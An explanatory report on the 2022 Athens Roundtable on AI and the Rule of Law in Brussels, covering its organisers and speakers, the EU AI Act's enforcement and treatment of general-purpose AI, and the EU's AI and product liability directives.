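# The Fourth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law (Brussels, 2022): the EU AI Act and liability for AI

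## What was the fourth Athens Roundtable, and who took part?

The fourth Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law was an international conference on how governments, courts and companies should govern artificial intelligence. It took place on 1 and 2 December 2022. People attended the first day in person at the European Parliament in Brussels or online, and the second day was online only. The first day focused on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and lawmakers were still negotiating. One session that day also covered how to divide responsibility among the firms that build an AI system and those that use it.

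The "rule of law" in the title is the principle that everyone, including governments, is accountable under public laws that independent courts apply. The official programme lists four themes under that heading: adopting AI in line with human rights and democratic values, enforcing laws on AI, carrying out international agreements, and measuring and evaluating AI systems. Each day ran from 4pm to 8pm Brussels time, which is morning and early afternoon in New York, and the last hour in Brussels was for networking. That left seven hours of sessions for 55 named people, an average of less than eight minutes each. Several keynotes had only five minutes.

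### The series before and after 2022

The roundtable began as a much smaller meeting about AI tools for lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019), more than 80 people met in Athens on 21 and 22 September 2019 to discuss whether the tools worked as their makers intended and whether the people using them were competent to do so.

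The second edition, held online on 16 and 17 November 2020, drew more than 700 people. In *Digital revolution and legal evolution*, a post on the European Parliament's research blog, Kritikos (2021) described a debate that still dealt largely with AI in courts and legal decisions. Speakers objected to letting opaque algorithms, possibly built on biased data, decide legal questions with no clear chain of accountability. Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the Parliament who then chaired its panel on science and technology (STOA), argued that Europe should prepare a legal framework for AI similar to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The Commission proposed the AI Act five months later. By the fourth edition, the organisers had moved from asking whether Europe needed such a law to asking how it would be enforced.

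The third edition, scheduled for 6 and 7 December 2021 according to a Council of Europe notice, was also online. Brussels was therefore the roundtable's first in-person meeting since 2019.

The fifth Roundtable met at George Washington University in Washington on 30 November and 1 December 2023 and discussed generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images (Elliott School, *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable*, 2023). The sixth met in December 2024 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that publishes principles on AI. The Greek outlet Infocom (2024) reported that its theme was international coordination on accountability. The seventh brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, and The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) summarises its debates on "red lines", or limits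 that no AI system should cross, and on serious AI incidents.

### Who organised it, and in what role

The Future Society and ELONtech, the European Law Observatory on New Technologies, organised the fourth edition. The Future Society is a non-profit, registered in the United States and Europe, that works on AI governance. ELONtech described itself as an initiative of professionals and researchers in law and technology. The event also had a partner, a patron, seven co-hosts and three supporters. The invitation on the European Commission's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2022) page lists the same names in the same roles. The table adds the people each body had on the programme.

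| Role | Body | Its people on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The Future Society | Nicolas Miailhe, Nicolas Moes |
| Organiser | ELONtech | Mantalena Kaili |
| Partner | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Vilas Dhar |
| Patron | The President of Greece, Katerina Sakellaropoulou | None from the presidency; two Greek ministers and one government official |
| Co-host | European Parliament | Eva Kaili, Eva Maydell, Brando Benifei |
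| Co-host | UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture | Gabriela Ramos, Tawfik Jelassi, Marielza Oliveira, Prateek Sibal |
| Co-host | OECD | Anthony Gooch, Karine Perset |
| Co-host | Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU | Marija Pejčinović Burić, Jan Kleijssen |
| Co-host | IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards | Clara Neppel, Ariel Conn, and a former general counsel, Eileen Lach |
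| Co-host | Cravath, a US law firm | Katherine Forrest |
| Co-host | Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business | Sasha Rubel, Michael Punke |
| Supporter | Jain Family Institute | None |
| Supporter | Arnold & Porter, a US law firm | Peter Schildkraut |
| Supporter | Debevoise & Plimpton, a US law firm | Anna Gressel, Avi Gesser |

Of the 55 people, 23 came from a body that was organising, funding or lending its name to the event. The 23 exclude Lach, who had left IEEE, and the Greek government's speakers. It is hard to tell which of those roles a given body had, because the programme contains no budget and "co-host" could mean giving money, a building, staff or only a logo. The Parliament plainly supplied the room. Amazon Web Services' role as a co-host is relevant because it sells AI services that the AI Act stood to regulate, but nothing in the programme indicates that co-hosts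 chose the questions.

Accounts of who founded the series also differ. Kritikos named IEEE's standards arm, The Future Society and ELONtech as co-founders. The 2022 programme names only the last two. A 2023 Newswire press release, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington*, names only The Future Society, as both co-founder and organiser. The release gives no reason for the change.

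ELONtech's executive director, Mantalena Kaili, is Eva Kaili's sister. According to ot.gr's *Qatargate* (2022), Politico reported in December 2022 that Eva Kaili had been an adviser to ELONtech and that two people with posts there were also on her list of parliamentary aides. Mantalena Kaili replied that her organisations had activities that did not explicitly follow her sister's agenda, and that ELONtech was not a legal entity and had never received funding.

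Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili on 9 December 2022, eight days after the Brussels session she was due to open, in an investigation into alleged payments by foreign states for influence in the Parliament. She faces charges of corruption, money laundering and participation in a criminal organisation, which she denies, according to Brezar's *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial* (Euronews, 2025). The Brussels Court of Appeal let the investigation continue in February 2026, according to LaPresse's *Qatargate court of appeal rules immunity remains intact investigation may continue* (2026). Police were still conducting interviews that September, according to Euractiv's *Qatargate*.

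### The speakers

Officials dominated. Sorted by main affiliation, 30 of the 55 people on the programme of the Athens Roundtable worked for public bodies:

- 13 for national governments, agencies or legislatures, five of them American;
- nine for intergovernmental organisations, including one from the military alliance NATO;
- six for the European Commission or the European Parliament;
- two as judges, one in Brazil and one in Tanzania.

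Technology companies had four speakers: two from Amazon Web Services, one from the AI developer Anthropic and one from Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance. Law firms and universities had four each. The remaining 13 came from non-profits, think tanks, professional associations and standards bodies. Some speakers fit more than one category. Forrest of Cravath was a former federal judge, and Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, also chaired the committee that advises the US government on AI.

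"Civil society" is the broadest of these labels, but the programme used it for a fairly narrow group, mostly policy organisations that specialise in AI, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Their representatives often chaired sessions rather than arguing a case, and on both of the first day's AI Act panels the person from a non-profit was the moderator. No trade union or consumer association appears among the 55 names. That is a noticeable gap for a meeting about who bears responsibility when AI goes wrong, because such groups commonly speak for the people who would bring the claims. The closest to a consumer representative was a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law.

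Apart from the judges from Brazil and Tanzania, everyone on the 2022 programme worked for a European, North American or international body. This is a narrower range than the organisers' publicity suggests, since they wrote of participants from 120 countries over the life of the series.

### What the record can support

The programme lists the speakers the organisers expected and the questions they planned to ask, but it is not evidence of who attended or what they said. Session times were subject to change, and a keynote slot on the first evening was still unfilled. Five speakers, including a US senator and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, were to appear by recording, so they could not have answered the other panellists. Politico's report, as summarised by ot.gr, at least confirms independently that the event took place in the first week of December with Eva Kaili as host.

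Other editions are better documented. Kritikos wrote an account of the 2020 meeting, the Washington meeting has full recordings, and the London meeting has a published report. The organisers do not appear to have issued a comparable summary for 2022, but they planned to live-stream the first day, so a recording may survive.

Attendance is equally uncertain. Before the event, the organisers put the total since 2019 at more than 3,600 "stakeholders". The release that Newswire carried in November 2023 put it at over 4,000 after four editions. The difference is about 400, but this is not a reliable figure for Brussels, because both totals are rounded and open-ended and the earlier one is odd. The first two editions drew roughly 800 people between them, so either the 2021 meeting attracted some 2,800 or the organisers were counting something wider than attendance, such as registrations or views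 of a stream.

### The law that the meeting was about

Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, each work out amendments. The proposal becomes law only when both approve the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed negotiations with the Commission, called trilogues. When the roundtable met, neither the Parliament nor the Council had adopted its position on the AI Act, so the text under discussion could still change a good deal. The Commission and the Parliament each had three people on the programme. The Council had no speaker of its own, but ministers and officials from four member states (the Czech Republic, France, Greece and Slovakia) represented governments that sit in it.

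The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, in four tiers.

1. It banned a short list of practices outright, such as "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities.
2. It allowed high-risk systems under strict conditions. These included AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The provider, meaning the party that develops the system or puts it on the market, would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.
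3. It required openness about certain other systems. People would have to know, for example, that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a faked video.
4. It left everything else free of new duties.

The tiers depend on use, so the same technology could be high-risk when one firm uses it and unregulated when another does. This works well enough for a program that only ranks job applicants, but it fits poorly with general-purpose AI, which can serve many uses, including ones its developer never planned. On 30 November 2022, the day before the Brussels session, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could draft a contract, write computer code or advise on a medical symptom. The programme does not mention ChatGPT, but the organisers had already scheduled a question on how the law should treat general-purpose systems, and within months people outside the field were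 asking it too.

The AI Act's rules are regulatory duties, which differ from liability for damage. Suppose a company screens job applications with an AI system that wrongly marks down women. A regulatory duty requires the system's provider to examine the training data for bias before anything goes wrong, and to keep records of having done so. A public authority can inspect those records and impose a fine, paid into public funds, even if no applicant has yet lost a job. Liability arises after the damage and is between private parties. A rejected applicant sues for compensation, and under ordinary fault-based rules she has to prove that someone acted wrongfully, that she suffered a loss, and that the wrongful conduct caused it. Under strict liability she does not have to prove wrongful conduct, but she still has to prove the loss and its cause.

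Neither kind of rule replaces the other, because a provider can breach its duties without hurting anyone, or meet them all and still sell a system that does harm. The Commission's draft AI Act gave injured people no right to compensation. The Commission addressed compensation in two separate directives on liability, which it proposed on 28 September 2022, nine weeks before the roundtable. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly across the EU.

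## How could the EU AI Act be enforced, and should it cover general-purpose AI?

In December 2022, lawmakers expected companies to check most high-risk AI systems themselves, with national authorities intervening if something went wrong after sale. They had not agreed whether the Act should also bind the developers of general-purpose AI. On 1 December, the roundtable held a 55-minute panel on enforcement and another on general-purpose AI.

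Six people were to speak on "The Path Towards an Enforceable EU AI Act", with Nicolas Moes of The Future Society as moderator. Werner Stengg was the digital expert in the private office of Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. Eva Kaili and Eva Maydell were members of the European Parliament. Ján Hargaš was a Slovak deputy minister, and Juraj Čorba was his ministry's expert on digital regulation. Katherine Forrest, the Cravath partner and former judge, had also been a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice. According to the Roundtable's programme, the panel would discuss the progress of negotiations, the compromises reached so far and the Act's "red lines". It would also discuss how to enforce the Act so that it "recognizably impacts the life and liberty" of citizens, and how the law would affect the rest of the world.

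The panel "Future-Proofing AI Governance" had four speakers: Lucilla Sioli, who ran the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry; Marek Havrda, the Czech deputy minister for European affairs; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Sasha Rubel, who led public policy at Amazon Web Services. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, moderated. The panel's questions were which AI capabilities regulators should know about, how the law should treat general-purpose systems, and how to divide responsibility across the value chain, the series of firms between a model's developer and the person it affects.

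No recording or speaker's account of either panel has been found, but several of the organisations had stated their views elsewhere in the preceding months, and the Council had already written its answer to both problems. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that went to ministers with the full text, shows that the member states' ambassadors had unanimously approved the compromise on 18 November. Ministers adopted it as their general approach, or negotiating position, on 6 December. Havrda's government, which held the Council presidency, had drafted the final version.

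The Parliament's position was much less settled than the Council's. Its members were still debating more than 3,000 amendments, so arguments made at the roundtable could still have influenced them, though it was too late to influence the Council. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were not on either panel, although Benifei was due to send recorded closing remarks.

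### Who would check a high-risk system

Software that ranks job applicants was high-risk in both the Commission's draft and the Council's, so the provider would have to assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. At the Paris Peace Forum on 11 November 2022, three weeks before the roundtable, Sioli said that companies would do much of the assessment themselves and could prove compliance by showing that they had followed agreed standards (European Commission's *European Human-Centric Approaches to AI & Collaborations Shown at PPF & COP27*). For some products, such as medical devices, EU law already required an outside body to check them.

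The scheme therefore depended on standards that nobody had yet written. Around the time of the roundtable, the Commission had published only a draft request for them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022).

After the sale, responsibility would pass to national market surveillance authorities, which already police the safety of other products. They could act on incidents or complaints. The Council added a right for anyone to complain to the authority about a suspected breach, but the authority would only have to handle the complaint under its own procedures. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her would not know to complain. The Council also wanted certain public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, which would help outsiders find these systems, but it did not extend this duty to private employers.

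A further change could have exempted some hiring tools from the strict rules. Under the Council's text, a system on the high-risk list would not count as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision. The Commission would have a year after the Act entered into force to explain what that meant. A vendor might argue that its ranking is accessory because a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 applications and the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

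National authorities would also impose the fines. The highest was €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater, and the Council reserved it for banned practices. Breaches of high-risk duties carried a lower ceiling. The Council capped the top fine for small and medium-sized firms at 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2022). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €600 million, while a firm just under the €50 million size limit would risk about €1.5 million. The lower cap keeps one mistake from closing a start-up. But a ten-person software firm can have hundreds of corporate customers, so its income is a poor guide to how many people it can harm.

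The Commission had proposed giving companies 24 months between the Act's entry into force and its application, and the Council wanted 36.

### A board or an office

Each member state would need officials who could examine a complex AI system, and the same system might be on sale in all 27 countries. The Commission had proposed an AI Board to coordinate the national authorities. The Council gave this board more autonomy and more tasks, with permanent subgroups for market surveillance authorities and for outside interests such as business. It also told the Commission to designate at least one EU testing facility and to set up a central pool of independent experts. National authorities would still decide whether to punish a company.

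Some in the Parliament wanted an AI Office instead. On 29 November, two days before the roundtable, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member working on the Act, argued at an online debate run by the Mozilla Foundation (2022) for an office that would centralise expertise and support both EU and national enforcement. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, also wanted to replace the board with an independent body that had its own funding and staff. The Future of Life Institute reported that the alliance compared this body to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

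The main argument for an office is that skills are scarce. A small country may struggle to hire even a few people who can test a large model, and 27 separate teams would repeat one another's work. The argument against is that a new body costs money and takes years to staff, and that a national labour inspectorate knows far more about local hiring practice than an office in Brussels would. The Council had already accepted the need for shared testing and experts, so the remaining disagreement was over whether to give this work a permanent staff and some independence from national governments.

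### Why general-purpose AI did not fit

Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A general-purpose model may have no such purpose.

Suppose an American company trains a language model on text from the web and sells access to it over the internet. A European start-up connects the model to a program that reads CVs and scores candidates, and an employer buys the program. Under the Commission's draft, the strict duties would fall first on the start-up, because it turned the model into a hiring tool. It would have to examine training data it has never seen. It could test whether scores drop when a CV has a woman's name, and perhaps correct for that, but it could not retrain the model. The developer has the data and the engineers, yet it would have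 no duties under the high-risk rules. But the developer knows nothing about the job or how the employer uses the scores, and most of its other customers may be summarising emails.

So neither firm alone has everything it needs to make the tool safe. Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, who was on the roundtable's programme for the second day, had raised this problem at a Parliament hearing in March 2022. He said the draft assumed "one AI system, one type of risk, one user", and that reality would be different. Jones (2022) summarised the hearing in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*.

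### Exempt it, regulate the developer, or decide later

Much of industry wanted to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. On 27 September 2022 ten industry associations led by BSA, a lobby group for software companies, urged the EU institutions to reject proposals to include it (BSA (2022)). They argued that the Act should stay "risk-based", with duties that follow from risky uses. This argument has some force, since a rule that treats a model as dangerous because someone might one day use it for hiring also burdens the thousands of customers who never will. BusinessEurope (2022), a confederation of employers' groups, praised the Council's narrower definition of AI and its approach to classifying high-risk systems, but still feared that the Act as a whole would hold back the use of AI in Europe.

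The Commission's public position was similar in principle. Sioli said in Paris that the EU was regulating certain applications in certain contexts, not AI as a technology. She did not discuss general-purpose systems there, and her remark does not rule out duties for their developers, but its plain meaning supports regulating the hiring tool rather than the model.

At the March hearing, several experts criticised an exemption in a draft then in circulation. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that it would shift liability from the American or Chinese owner of a model to the European company using it. Catelijne Muller, president of the non-profit ALLAI, compared general-purpose models to chemicals, whose makers carry responsibility even when they do not know every eventual use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that checking a model once at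 its source makes more sense than asking many small firms to check it separately. His argument works better for flaws in the model itself, such as a general tendency to rate women lower, than for flaws that appear only in a particular setting, such as when an employer asks the tool to favour candidates without career breaks.

In May 2022, while France held the Council presidency, it proposed text that would have required developers of general-purpose AI to show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to run a risk management system, according to *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). In October, the Future of Life Institute and nine other civil society groups asked the Parliament for duties that would apply before a general-purpose system reached the market. They still wanted downstream firms to bear some duties, but argued that these should match each firm's control, resources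 and capabilities, and that developers usually had more of all three (Future of Life Institute, *FLI October 2022 Newsletter*, 2022).

Open-source models complicate this, because their developers may be small and give the model away. At Mozilla's debate, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, supported regulation but warned against rules that no one could meet. She noted that unbiased data does not exist. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla argued that big companies would gain if the burden fell on the smaller firms downstream. He added that several firms may train the same system at different stages, so more than one might have to meet the rules on data.

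The Council left the details to a later implementing act, a set of rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law, subject to a vote by a committee of member states. A general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had adapted them, which it would have to do within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Developers would then assess their own compliance, keep technical documents available for ten years and give firms building high-risk products the information they needed.

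A developer could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of misuse, it would have to take measures to stop it. In the hiring example, the developer would have had to exclude credit scoring, exam marking and everything else on the list as well as recruitment, giving up the business from all of them. The exemption's usefulness would depend on what counted as a "sufficient" reason to expect misuse, and it is hard to see how the maker of a popular chatbot could claim to have none.

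Waiting had an advantage, because technical rules written that autumn, just as ChatGPT appeared, might soon have become outdated. The Council of the EU also required a consultation and a detailed impact assessment first. But a start-up choosing a model in the meantime would not know what help its supplier had to give it. The procedure also favoured governments over the elected Parliament. One reason the Council gave for it was that member states would "keep the final say".

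### What the 2024 Act settled

The Parliament rejected the delay and in June 2023 adopted a position that put requirements for "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on, directly into the law. A paper from the Council of the EU set out the two approaches side by side for the negotiations. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that then challenged the Parliament's approach, even though France had pressed for duties on developers the year before. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

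The Act places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models than on developers of high-risk systems. All developers of general-purpose models must document the model and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source developers. If a model poses "systemic risk" to society, its developer must also evaluate it, test it rigorously and secure it against attack. The start-up in the hiring example still carries the main high-risk duties, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. However, the model's supplier now has to tell the start-up what the model can and cannot do.

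The Future Society endorsed this design in January 2024, when it urged governments and the Parliament to approve the Act. It argued that the strictest duties would fall on only a handful of companies and that smaller firms would gain legal clarity (The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024)). No statement of its position from 2022 has come to light. Its argument fairly describes the benefit to small developers but is less reassuring for job applicants. A model too weak to threaten society as a whole can still rank applicants unfairly, and the start-up would have to do most of the work of finding that out.

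The negotiators combined the rival designs for enforcement. National authorities supervise high-risk systems and the AI Board coordinates the authorities' work, much as the Council wanted. An AI Office with its own staff supervises general-purpose models, but it is part of the Commission and not the independent body that the Digital SME Alliance had hoped for. The top fine for banned practices rose to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

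### Where enforcement stands in late 2026

The Act became law in 2024 and has taken effect in stages. In 2026 the Council and the Parliament amended it through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

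| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; transparency duties for some content generators already on the market |
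| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The hiring tool's provider originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, so the delay for listed uses is 16 months. Lawmakers delayed the deadline partly because the technical standards were late and partly because member states had trouble setting up national supervision. The 2022 design had relied on standards to guide companies' own checks and on national authorities to catch what those checks missed.

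Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that they only gave the EU more time. People who want stronger protection have a different reason to object to the delay, since applicants must wait until the end of 2027 for safeguards that the Commission proposed in 2021.

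For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. The sample is small, and companies supplied only two of the 22 responses in the first round and one of the 19 in the second, so the results provide little evidence of what industry thinks.

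The authorities have at least begun to organise. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) reports that the AI Board met on 17 September 2026 with enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance on its agenda. The authorities can already act on banned practices and, through the Commission, on general-purpose models, but they cannot yet penalise the provider of a hiring tool for neglecting the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

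## Who should be liable when an AI system causes harm?

When a defective AI system injures someone in the EU, its maker can owe compensation even if nobody proves the maker was careless. This rule covers systems that reach the market from 9 December 2026. People who claim that a hospital or other user was careless with a system get no special help in proving it, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal on that subject in 2025.

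Both measures were recent proposals when the roundtable met, but its programme contains no session on liability law. The subject came up in the last of three questions for the panel on general-purpose AI: "How can we effectively allocate responsibility across the value chain?" "Responsibility" could equally mean duties under the AI Act or compensation, and nothing on record shows which the panellists discussed. The moderator's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had published its position on compensation in November.

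### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Suppose a hospital buys software that analyses chest scans. The company that sells it (the vendor) built it on an image-recognition model from another firm (the developer). The software marks a patient's scan as clear, and the hospital sends her home. A year later, doctors find a tumour that was visible on the original scan.

Any of the three may have been careless. The developer may have trained its model on too few scans of women, the vendor may have tested it too little, or the hospital may have used a scanner that the instructions ruled out. The patient can't tell these failures apart because each produces the same wrong result. The error came from a model with millions of numerical settings, not from a person who decided to ignore her tumour. Even an expert with full access to the model might struggle to trace the error to one decision. The patient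 has no access, and she may not know that the developer exists.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), the proposal on fault-based claims, attributed the problem to the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI. It warned that high upfront costs could deter victims from suing. Companies also struggled to insure the risk because they could not predict how courts in 27 countries would treat them. In a 2020 survey, 43% of firms that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle, making it the most cited external one.

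### The AI Liability Directive: help with proving fault

The proposal left each country's definition of fault alone and changed two rules of evidence.

One proposed rule concerned access to documents. A person who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed her could ask the system's provider or user for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before she sued. She would need to present enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court would order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had breached the duty in question unless it proved otherwise.

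The other change concerned the link between the defendant's fault and what the system did. A court would presume that link if three conditions held:

1. The defendant had breached a duty that directly protects against the kind of damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove the breach, unless the court had already presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence.
2. The breach was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, to have influenced the system's output.
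3. The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The presumption therefore covered only the link between the careless act and the wrong output. The claimant still had to prove the carelessness and show that the output caused the harm. The defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have produced the wrong output. With a high-risk system, the defendant could also block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to the evidence and expertise she needed to prove the link. With other systems, the presumption would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

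Breaches of the AI Act were central. The only faults that counted against the provider of a high-risk system were failures to meet the Act's listed requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or prompt correction of problems. An injured patient could not rely on a provider's failure to file documents with an authority, because filing does not protect anyone from physical injury. The faults that counted against a user included ignoring the instructions and feeding the system unsuitable data.

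The directive's preamble excluded cases where the AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision, which would have mattered a great deal in medicine. The Commission reasoned that such harm traces back to a human act, so proof is no harder than usual. That is doubtful for diagnostic software, because a radiologist may reasonably have trusted a tool that is nearly always right. The fault then lies with the vendor or the developer, and the patient still has to prove what went wrong inside the model.

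### The Product Liability Directive: a defect instead of a fault

On the same day, the Commission proposed replacing the EU's 1985 law on defective products. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the replacement, the *Directive on liability for defective products*, in 2024. It settles an old doubt by counting software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet, and it treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

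A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the manual.

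The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, with help in several situations:

- If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, the court also presumes a defect. A missing activity log, where the law demands one, is an example.
- If the product obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes, the court again presumes a defect.
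- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Under these rules, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the job applicant whom hiring software marks down for being a woman cannot claim under this directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for her to claim under national law, where that law compensates discrimination.

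Manufacturers also keep a defence that could matter for AI. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under their control. A firm cannot rely on its own ignorance, but the defence might cover a flaw that no known test would reveal. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

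### The patient's claim by each route

If a radiologist checked the software's result before the hospital sent the patient home, the AI Liability Directive would probably not have applied. If the hospital instead let the software clear scans on its own, the patient could have considered suing three defendants.

| Defendant | Fault-based claim under the 2022 proposal | Product claim under the 2024 directive |
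|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the diagnostic software | Prove a breach of a listed AI Act duty, and that the wrong result caused her injury | Prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury |
| Developer of the underlying model | Prove fault under national law, probably without a disclosure order, because the draft AI Act gave the developer no high-risk duties | Prove that the model itself was defective and that this caused her injury |
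| Hospital | Prove, for example, that it ignored the instructions, and that the wrong result caused her injury | No claim, unless the hospital made or substantially modified the software |

Suppose she obtains the vendor's records, and they show that the training data included hardly any scans of women her age. Under fault-based liability, that gap could breach the AI Act's duty on data quality. It could plausibly explain the missed tumour, so the court would presume that it caused the error. She would then need medical evidence that a correct result would have led to earlier treatment and a better outcome. The vendor might answer that the tumour was too faint for any software to detect.

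In a product liability claim, the same breach would probably lead the court to presume a defect, and the vendor's diligence would be irrelevant. She could also prove a defect without the AI Act, by showing that the software missed tumours that the public would expect it to find. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not start until 2 August 2028, so until then she would have to rely on this alternative or on other safety law, such as the rules on medical devices.

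The product route also answers the roundtable's question about the value chain. If the model is defective, the patient can claim the full sum from either the vendor or the developer and leave them to divide the cost. If the developer is outside the EU, she can claim from its importer or authorised representative. No contract between the companies can reduce what she receives. But she still has to show that the model was defective, and the developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it was safe enough until the vendor adapted it for medicine.

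That claim would fail if the software was sound and the hospital misused it. She would then need a fault-based claim under national law, without the help the AI Liability Directive would have offered.

### Should liability be strict?

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Commission's fault-based proposal in its *FLI Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) but considered it too weak. It wanted strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI. For all other systems, it wanted to keep fault-based liability but reverse the burden of proof, so that the operator would have to show that it had taken enough care. It also objected that the proposal did not specify which firm in the chain should pay. It argued that the operator with the most control over the risk should pay and could then seek repayment from the others.

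The institute's main argument was that courts would struggle to determine fault. They would have to decide how careful a developer should have been, when even developers cannot fully predict how their AI systems will behave. Strict liability removes that question. European countries already apply it to useful but dangerous things such as motor vehicles, explosives and nuclear power, where some risk remains however careful people are. The institute added that general-purpose models sit at the start of the value chain, so a developer that escapes liability has little reason to prevent harm further down.

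In the Commission's public consultation, which drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, citizens and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses called this disproportionate, though smaller firms were fairly open to easing the burden of proof. The European Parliament had asked in October 2020 for strict liability for a limited group of AI technologies.

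The Commission declined for the time being, arguing that national legal traditions differed and that AI products that could endanger the general public were not yet widely available. It planned to reconsider five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, or about seven years after the directive took effect. It also refused to reverse the burden of proof, arguing that greater exposure to claims might hamper innovation.

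There was little evidence for that fear. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, but it expected the gain to come from clearer and more uniform rules, which a strict regime could also provide. The institute's opposite claim, that liability encourages companies to invent safer products, is plausible but equally hard to measure in advance.

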